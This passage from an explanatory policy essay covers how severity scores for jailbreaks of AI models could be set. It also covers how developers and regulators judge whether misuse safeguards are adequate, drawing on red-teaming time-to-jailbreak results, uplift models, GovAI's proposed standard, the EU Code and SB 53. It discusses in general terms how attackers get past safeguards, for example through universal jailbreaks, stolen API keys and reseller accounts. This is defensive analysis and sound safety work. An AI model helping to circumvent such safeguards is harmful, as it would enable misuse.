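The public trick gets more than twice the points, even though it barely helps anyone. Whether this is a mistake depends on what a point means. If each point stands for a threefold increase in risk, adding points multiplies the factors behind them, which is a reasonable way to combine how much a jailbreak helps with how many people can use it. The seven-point difference would then mean that the public trick is 3<sup>7</sup>, or about 2,200, times as dangerous.

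That would be right only if a point on one axis always increased risk as much as a point on another. Nobody has the data to check this. For example, publishing a jailbreak might multiply the number of attackers by a thousand, while a one-point increase in capability gain might turn an annoyance into a disaster.

The logarithmic reading also explains why the scale needs a special rule for jailbreaks with no capability gain. If the gain is zero, the multiplied risk is also zero, and zero has no logarithm, so no ordinary score can represent it. The rule fixes this but creates a large jump. In the example, the public trick scores 13 points with a gain of 1 but would be rated CJS-0 with a gain of 0. Two assessors who disagree slightly about whether weaker models can do the same thing could therefore give very different ratings.

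Assessors can't go below the floor, so they can correct an underestimate but not an overestimate. They could raise the expert technique's rating, but they would have to leave the public trick at 13 points or more. This caution is understandable in a company that wants to show it isn't playing down its own failures. The floor would do more harm if governments tied automatic measures to the levels, since they might then withdraw a useful model over a trick that helps almost nobody.

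Experience with software flaws gives another reason for caution. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing what to fix by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at random. CVSS scores rate how bad a flaw could be, but don't reflect whether attackers are using it or whether the affected system matters. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced its CVSS-based rules for federal agencies with a decision process that accounts for more of this context.

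A second system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations that use it can cover the same amount of risk with an eighth of the work. A similar forecast for jailbreaks would need good records of which ones attackers use, but developers' threat reports include only the cases that developers detect and choose to publish.

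Resilient Cyber also argues that severity depends on where a model is deployed. The same jailbreak is much more serious for an agent that can change a company's live systems than for a customer service chatbot. Anthropic's four axes don't include this, so each company that uses the model would have to adjust the rating for itself. Most companies never adjusted CVSS scores this way, and the newsletter expects the same with jailbreak ratings.

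### A moving baseline

Measuring capability gain against existing tools is right for deciding whether to close a particular jailbreak, because closing it protects nobody if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. But a jailbreak's rating can then fall for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a competitor releasing a product with weak safeguards or someone publishing a capable open-weight model. A developer whose safeguards fail could truthfully report fewer severe jailbreaks while the total danger from AI was growing.

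A series of small gains creates a similar problem. Suppose five companies each release a model slightly better at hacking than the last, and someone jailbreaks each one soon after its launch. Each jailbreak gets a low score on that axis because it adds only a little to what the previous model offered, even though the fifth offers attackers much more than the tools available before the first release. No single rating would record that total gain, so governments would also need to track attackers' overall capabilities against a fixed starting point.

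The baseline also needs a precise definition. Anthropic's draft refers to tools that attackers already have, such as scanners and publicly deployed models, but doesn't specify whether the baseline includes what those models can do when jailbroken. The difference could be large. FAR.AI spent an average of $58 per universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5, so an attacker with similar software could cheaply obtain much of what Grok's safeguards are meant to withhold. If the baseline includes those abilities, one company's weak safeguards lower the severity rating of jailbreaks at every other company. If it excludes them, the scale overstates what an attacker gains from a jailbreak.

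Every rating therefore needs a date, and somebody has to repeat the comparison when new models come out. A secret jailbreak can become more severe when someone publishes it, then less severe as other tools gain the capabilities it unlocks.

### Who does the rating

Developers have an interest in low ratings, and in Gleave's experience they already dispute the severity of outside findings. The zero-gain rule gives them an easy way to avoid a high rating, because they can end the scoring by showing that one other model produces the same answer. Resilient Cyber compares this to software companies rating the flaws in their own products. It would prefer an independent body to maintain the scale, and suggests OWASP, a non-profit that sets widely used software security standards.

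OWASP is already developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which covers many kinds of weakness besides jailbreaks. The project's founding members include people from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA), Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. The newsletter's author is also a founding member, and so isn't a neutral judge of which organization should develop the scale. But the argument for a single independent scale doesn't depend on which organization develops it. If each developer and regulator used its own scale, one might rate a jailbreak "high" and another might rate the same jailbreak "medium".

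CNAS proposes that the government rate jailbreaks. CAISI and the NSA would collect reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and variants of it, and test it on models from across the industry before rating its severity. Testing variants would address the main gap in the published evidence on Fable 5, since it would show whether Amazon's technique worked on harder problems. The government's response would depend on the rating, and could range from asking for a fix to limiting access to verified users or taking the model offline.

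A government that has just suspended a model may be reluctant to rate the jailbreak as trivial, and its officials know less about the model than the developer does. Publishing the score on each axis and the list of models used for comparison would let others check the reasoning without learning how the jailbreak works.

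## From test results to a decision about risk

A severity rating can help a developer decide how quickly to fix a jailbreak. Deciding whether to release a model is harder, because the developer expects someone to break its safeguards eventually and has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A test result alone isn't enough to make that judgment. If experts need seven hours to find a universal jailbreak, the safeguards may protect well against people who give up after a few minutes but hardly at all against a group that will work for months.

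### Five principles and one imagined developer

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* proposes five principles that together form a step-by-step plan. A developer might follow the plan, for example, before releasing a chatbot that could help a novice make a biological weapon if it had no safeguards.

The developer first states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, as the AI Security Institute advises. It writes that the safeguards must stop a novice who works alone and has less than $30,000 from getting substantial help with such a weapon.

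It then lists the safeguards it plans to use. System safeguards, such as refusal training and classifiers, stop users from getting harmful help from the chatbot. Access safeguards, such as identity checks and bans, keep attackers off the system. Maintenance safeguards, such as a bounty programme and regular retraining, keep the others effective over time.

The third principle is to document evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. The developer runs a fixed benchmark and an automated attack, then hires outside experts, who need seven hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. The institute considers third parties important to this step, whether they gather the evidence or assess the developer's.

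New jailbreaks can weaken the safeguards after release, so the developer also needs to plan regular reassessments. It decides to repeat the tests every month, and sooner if a new type of attack becomes public.

Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and writes a justification. The institute recommends asking relevant third parties to critique the justification, and sees value in publishing a version with sensitive details removed.

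At this last step, the imagined developer can't use the five principles to decide whether seven hours is enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses this gap. To base a decision on a test, a developer needs a threshold for the result, which it can set only if it knows how the result relates to risk.

### What seven hours means for different attackers

A simple calculation shows why the same result can be reassuring or alarming. It is an illustration, and its figures don't describe any real product. By the earlier formula for search times, which assumes a constant chance of success, an attacker who spends *h* hours when the average search takes *m* hours succeeds with probability

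1 − *e*<sup>−*h*/*m*</sup>

| Time the attacker spends | Average search of 10 minutes | Average search of 7 hours | Average search of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 95% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 10 hours | Nearly 100% | 76% | 10% |
| 200 hours | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 86% |

Raising the average time needed to get past the safeguards from 10 minutes to seven hours stops most casual attackers but makes no practical difference to someone with 200 hours to spend. Even if the average were 100 hours, that person would probably succeed.

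Suppose that 1,000 people each try for half an hour, 50 try for ten hours and two try for 200 hours. If finding a jailbreak takes 10 minutes on average, about 1,002 of them succeed. If it takes seven hours on average, about 109 do, a drop of nearly 90%. But if making the weapon takes months, perhaps only the two most patient attackers could have finished it, and both still find a jailbreak. The number of people who find a jailbreak can therefore fall a great deal while the risk of a catastrophe hardly changes.

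Account bans help by using up the attacker's time. Suppose the developer bans each account after an hour of attacks, and the attacker needs four hours to get a new one. An attacker with ten hours can then search for only two. If the average search takes seven hours, the bans lower the chance of success from 76% to 25%. The bans make almost no difference if the average is 10 minutes, because the attacker will nearly always succeed before the first one. An attacker with 200 hours gets 40 hours of searching. That is nearly always enough if the average is seven hours, but the bans lower the chance from 86% to 33% if the average is 100 hours.

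Bans work much better against patient attackers if identity checks limit how many accounts a person can open. With a limit of three accounts, nobody could search for more than three hours. An attacker's chance of success would be at most 35% if success took an average of seven hours of searching, and at most 3% if it took 100. Stolen API keys and shared reseller accounts would weaken this limit, and Anthropic has found both in real cases.

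The calculation leaves out what happens after someone finds a jailbreak. If they publish it, other attackers won't need to search for one. If they keep it secret, they still have to use it many times before they lose their accounts or the developer fixes it.

### From hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could turn red-teaming results into an estimate of harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. In this example, a hypothetical developer has a model capable enough to be dangerous without safeguards. The developer argues that safeguards keep the model's expected harm below a chosen threshold, such as a number of deaths or an amount of financial damage per year.

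Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the help an attacker would need. Red-teamers may attempt these in any order, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). For each red-teamer, the developer then plots a curve of how many requests they had got the model to fulfill after a given time. The curve is more informative than the time to the first jailbreak because it also shows how much that jailbreak unlocks.

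Testing every safeguard at once would be awkward, because red-teamers would keep losing their accounts. In the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds time to their results. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and experts estimate the effect of illegal methods that the team can't try.

The developer also retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. A red-teamer could use one jailbreak on the whole set of requests before the next update, but the experts in the example think a real novice would benefit from at most three answers a day. So during the test, the developer updates the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first.

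Red-teamers earn a bonus for showing that the risk is high. They own no shares in the company, because shareholders could profit from a release. They may use anything a novice could, including other AI models and jailbreaks for sale online.

The next step is an "uplift model", which treats safeguards as a delay. Let *a* be the number of attempts per year, *D* the average damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long attackers are willing to keep going, and *p*(*t*) the chance that an attempt lasting a time *t* succeeds. The expected harm per year is

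*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The developer calculates *R* for a world with the protected model and for one without any model, and the difference is the harm the model adds. (The paper's formula for the world without a model contains the success probability for the unprotected model, apparently a misprint.)

Red-teaming supplies the delay. Suppose an attacker makes *Q* requests per day, and needs *E*(*r*) extra days to get *r* of them past the safeguards. Then

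*p*<sub>protected</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>unprotected</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

The attacker reaches the same chance of success as with an unprotected model, but *E*(*r*) days later. Safeguards reduce harm because some attackers give up during the delay.

Suppose, again as an illustration, that ten people a year start a weapons project using the imagined developer's chatbot. Each needs answers to 100 requests, at five a day, and then has a 1% chance of success. The time they are willing to spend follows an exponential distribution with an average of 20 days. Finding a universal jailbreak takes one seven-hour working day.

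| Safeguards | Days needed | Attackers who last that long | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 37% | One in 27 years |
| The developer never fixes the jailbreak | 21 | 35% | One in 29 years |
| The developer fixes each jailbreak after one day of use | 40 | 14% | One in 74 years |

If the jailbreak keeps working, the seven-hour search lowers the risk by only about 5%. If the developer fixes jailbreaks daily, the attacker has to find 20 instead of one, and the risk falls by 63%. The time experts need to find a jailbreak is therefore little use for estimating risk unless the developer also reports how long a jailbreak lasts.

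After release, the hypothetical developer keeps testing, because many more people can now look for weaknesses. Its red team invents new jailbreaks and searches social media and black markets for existing ones. If the developer estimates that the risk will exceed the threshold, it has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month is fast enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still needed time to carry out their projects. The one-month limit is arbitrary, and the researchers say a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

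A developer doesn't need this calculation if it can show that the model wouldn't add unacceptable risk even without safeguards, which is how OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss. The AI Security Institute also mentions a third approach, making society more resilient, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. In the formula, that would lower the damage *D* or the chance of success.

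### The assumptions that carry most weight

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error would overstate the risk. These matter most:

| Assumption | What goes wrong if it is false |
|---|---|
| Novices who follow one known route account for all the significant added risk | The estimate leaves out experts, organised groups and other routes |
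| The test requests represent what attackers would ask | Attackers may need only requests that are easier to disguise |
| Red-teamers are at least as skilled and motivated as attackers | The measured delay is too long |
| Attempts are independent, and their number stays the same | One public jailbreak could help many attackers and encourage others to start |
| The model affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes | The model might help people do things they could never do alone |
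| The developer notices weakened safeguards and responds within a month | A secret jailbreak could keep working while the estimated risk stays low |

A developer has some control over the red team's skill and motivation, because it chooses and pays the testers. It has much less evidence about how many people would attempt an attack and how long they would persist. The safety case relies on expert judgement for both. Threat reports cover only detected misuse, so they can't replace that judgement.

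It is also doubtful that attackers succeed or fail independently, because a group that trains its members in jailbreaking, as Boko Haram reportedly did, could teach them all the same useful technique. A developer could allow for this by assuming that every attacker has the best jailbreak any red-teamer found. That would be cautious, but it might make the risk estimate so high that no capable model would pass.

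Clymer and colleagues consider the method difficult to justify where a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, and they leave fast attacks as an open problem. The method therefore excludes much of cybercrime, where an attack can succeed within hours.

### The objection of false precision

Critics can object that such a model turns guesses into an impressive number. Suppose the developer guesses the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success, and each guess has a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of the true value. If the errors are independent and lognormal, the 90% range for the expected harm runs from about 1/54 of the best estimate to 54 times it. The developer could easily choose defensible inputs that put the result below its threshold.

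Clymer and colleagues agree that theirs is a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, as long as people are cautious about results that depend heavily on the model's details. They also warn that making every input extremely conservative could raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

Developers have to judge how much risk to accept even if they don't state a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company without an explicit limit on risk still sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, and that outsiders find an implicit limit hard to examine. An explicit limit also makes it obvious if the company later weakens its standards. The paper scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies, and all 12 got less than 25% on defining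 how much risk they would accept. The companies often used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions.

Many of the uncertain inputs also cancel out when a developer compares two sets of safeguards. In the illustration, daily fixes lower the expected harm by 63% whether ten people or 1,000 start a project each year, and however much damage a successful one would do. The reduction still depends on one uncertain input, which is how long attackers persist.

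The objection is therefore much stronger when a developer uses the model to prove that risk is below a fixed threshold than when it uses the model to choose between safeguards. But the safety case's main claim is about a fixed threshold. A developer making this claim should at least publish the range of results that plausible inputs produce, and say which inputs would change its decision.

### GovAI's proposal for a common standard

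Even if developers agreed on how to calculate risk, outsiders would need comparable test results to check the inputs. In 2026 GovAI published *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, which makes seven recommendations under four principles.

| Principle | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Comparability across companies | 1. Report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, together with false refusals. 2. Report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do. |
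| Accounting for where and how people use the model | 3. Judge the safeguards separately for each major version of the service. |
| Treating safeguards as dynamic | 4. Specify how the safeguards must become stronger as the model's biological uplift increases within a capability tier. 5. Report how new findings lead to reassessment and changes. |
| Preserving legitimate science | 6. Introduce special access for vetted researchers as models become more capable. 7. Add other oversight if these researchers get a model with fewer restrictions. |

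Developers already do some of this. OpenAI published SecureBio's results for both harmful and harmless requests, and reserves its most sensitive biology help for vetted users. For cybersecurity, it has reported how well a jailbroken GPT-5.6 performed on long tasks. Under the second recommendation, developers would report the same kind of information for biology. Under the first, Anthropic would have to publish how well its new biology classifier catches harmful requests, as well as how much it reduced blocking.

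Companies' results are hard to compare mainly because they use different tests and definitions, even of a universal jailbreak. The benchmark in SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* could serve as a shared test for biology. But shared tests can stop being informative once models score near the top. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had rapidly reached that point on the public biology benchmarks that developers most often reported. It also found that the methods and results of many other biological evaluations were very opaque, perhaps partly because publishing the details could help attackers.

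Reporting standards are more developed for model capabilities than for safeguards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares reports on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with STREAM, an existing standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests. Those tests measure capability, so a report could fully meet the standard without showing how long the safeguards would withstand an attack.

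NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) aims to clarify this distinction. Its organisers separate tests of the underlying model, of the configured system, of a set of safeguards, and of how much AI access changes what people can do. If a developer reported only "biology results", readers couldn't tell which of the four it had measured.

GovAI's third recommendation matters because attackers can choose the weakest version of a service. A company might offer the same model through its own website, where a jailbreak takes 100 hours to find, and through a partner's site, where it takes 10 minutes. An attacker who can use both sites needs only 10 minutes, so averaging the two times would overstate the model's protection.

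The GovAI report also outlines "safeguard levels", which would combine several results to judge whether the safeguards are adequate against a given type of attacker. Like the severity scores for jailbreaks, a combined level could hide a serious weakness behind several good results. There is also little agreement on how to weigh the parts. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) does not recommend an ideal combination of safeguards, because researchers were still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks. GovAI acknowledges that current tests mostly cover safeguards on the model itself and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. Those measures had the most effect on the patient attackers in the illustrations above.

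### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act sets binding rules for general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code or by other adequate means. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and the Commission's list of signatories doesn't include Meta or DeepSeek.

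That chapter, part of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), applies to the most advanced models. It requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. Companies must account for how they release the model, because a safeguard that is adequate behind an API may not be for an open-weight model.

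Companies must also test their safeguards, and test them more thoroughly the more the decision to release depends on them. They have to consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got past them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. Qualified independent evaluators must take part unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one that a company has already shown to be acceptable, or the company searched early but couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The Code suggests that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations.

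A company may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for people getting around the safeguards. Otherwise, it must take measures such as withholding the model, restricting it or improving the safeguards, and then assess the risk again. The Code accepts qualitative estimates such as "moderate" as well as numbers, so a company doesn't need an uplift model like the one in the safety case.

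Before release, the company sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its decision and describes the conditions under which the justification would fail. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has seriously undermined the justification. A new universal jailbreak could easily qualify if the company had argued that such jailbreaks were very hard to find. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report at least every six months.

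The Code also limits the secrecy that Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticised. Companies must give some independent evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of a finding by more than 30 working days. They may delay it longer if publication would materially increase the risk, and this exception may apply to many of the most serious jailbreaks.

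The rules took effect on August 2, 2025. The Commission gained the power to request information, demand access to models and order recalls in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) adds that enforcement for models already on the market begins only in August 2027. Between those dates, the Commission can enforce the rules only for newer models.

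### What California requires

California's SB 53 focuses on disclosure. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

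Each of these companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to several tasks, including checking before release whether its safeguards are adequate and using third parties to assess how effective those safeguards are. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

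SB 53 doesn't require any particular test or result, and unlike the EU's Code, it doesn't generally require safeguards to withstand jailbreaks. A company could promise very little outside testing in its framework and still comply, as long as it described its approach and followed it. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that called its safeguards unbroken while hiding a serious jailbreak could face a penalty. Stelling and colleagues report that fines can reach $1 million per violation of a company's own framework, but say it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

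The law's list of incidents that companies must report doesn't include the discovery of a jailbreak, though it would include catastrophic harm resulting from one. The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form, but only if the source isn't a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore couldn't use the exclusion merely because a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. This baseline is stricter than the one in Anthropic's draft severity scale.

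Neither the EU's Code nor SB 53 sets a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of hours that safeguards must last, so each company has to decide how much protection is enough. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might write one framework that draws on both sets of rules. For instance, if a model could carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself, the example framework would require users to pass identity checks before using the model's most advanced hacking abilities. METR, which evaluates AI models, warns that it doesn't believe the example framework "reduces risks to acceptable levels".
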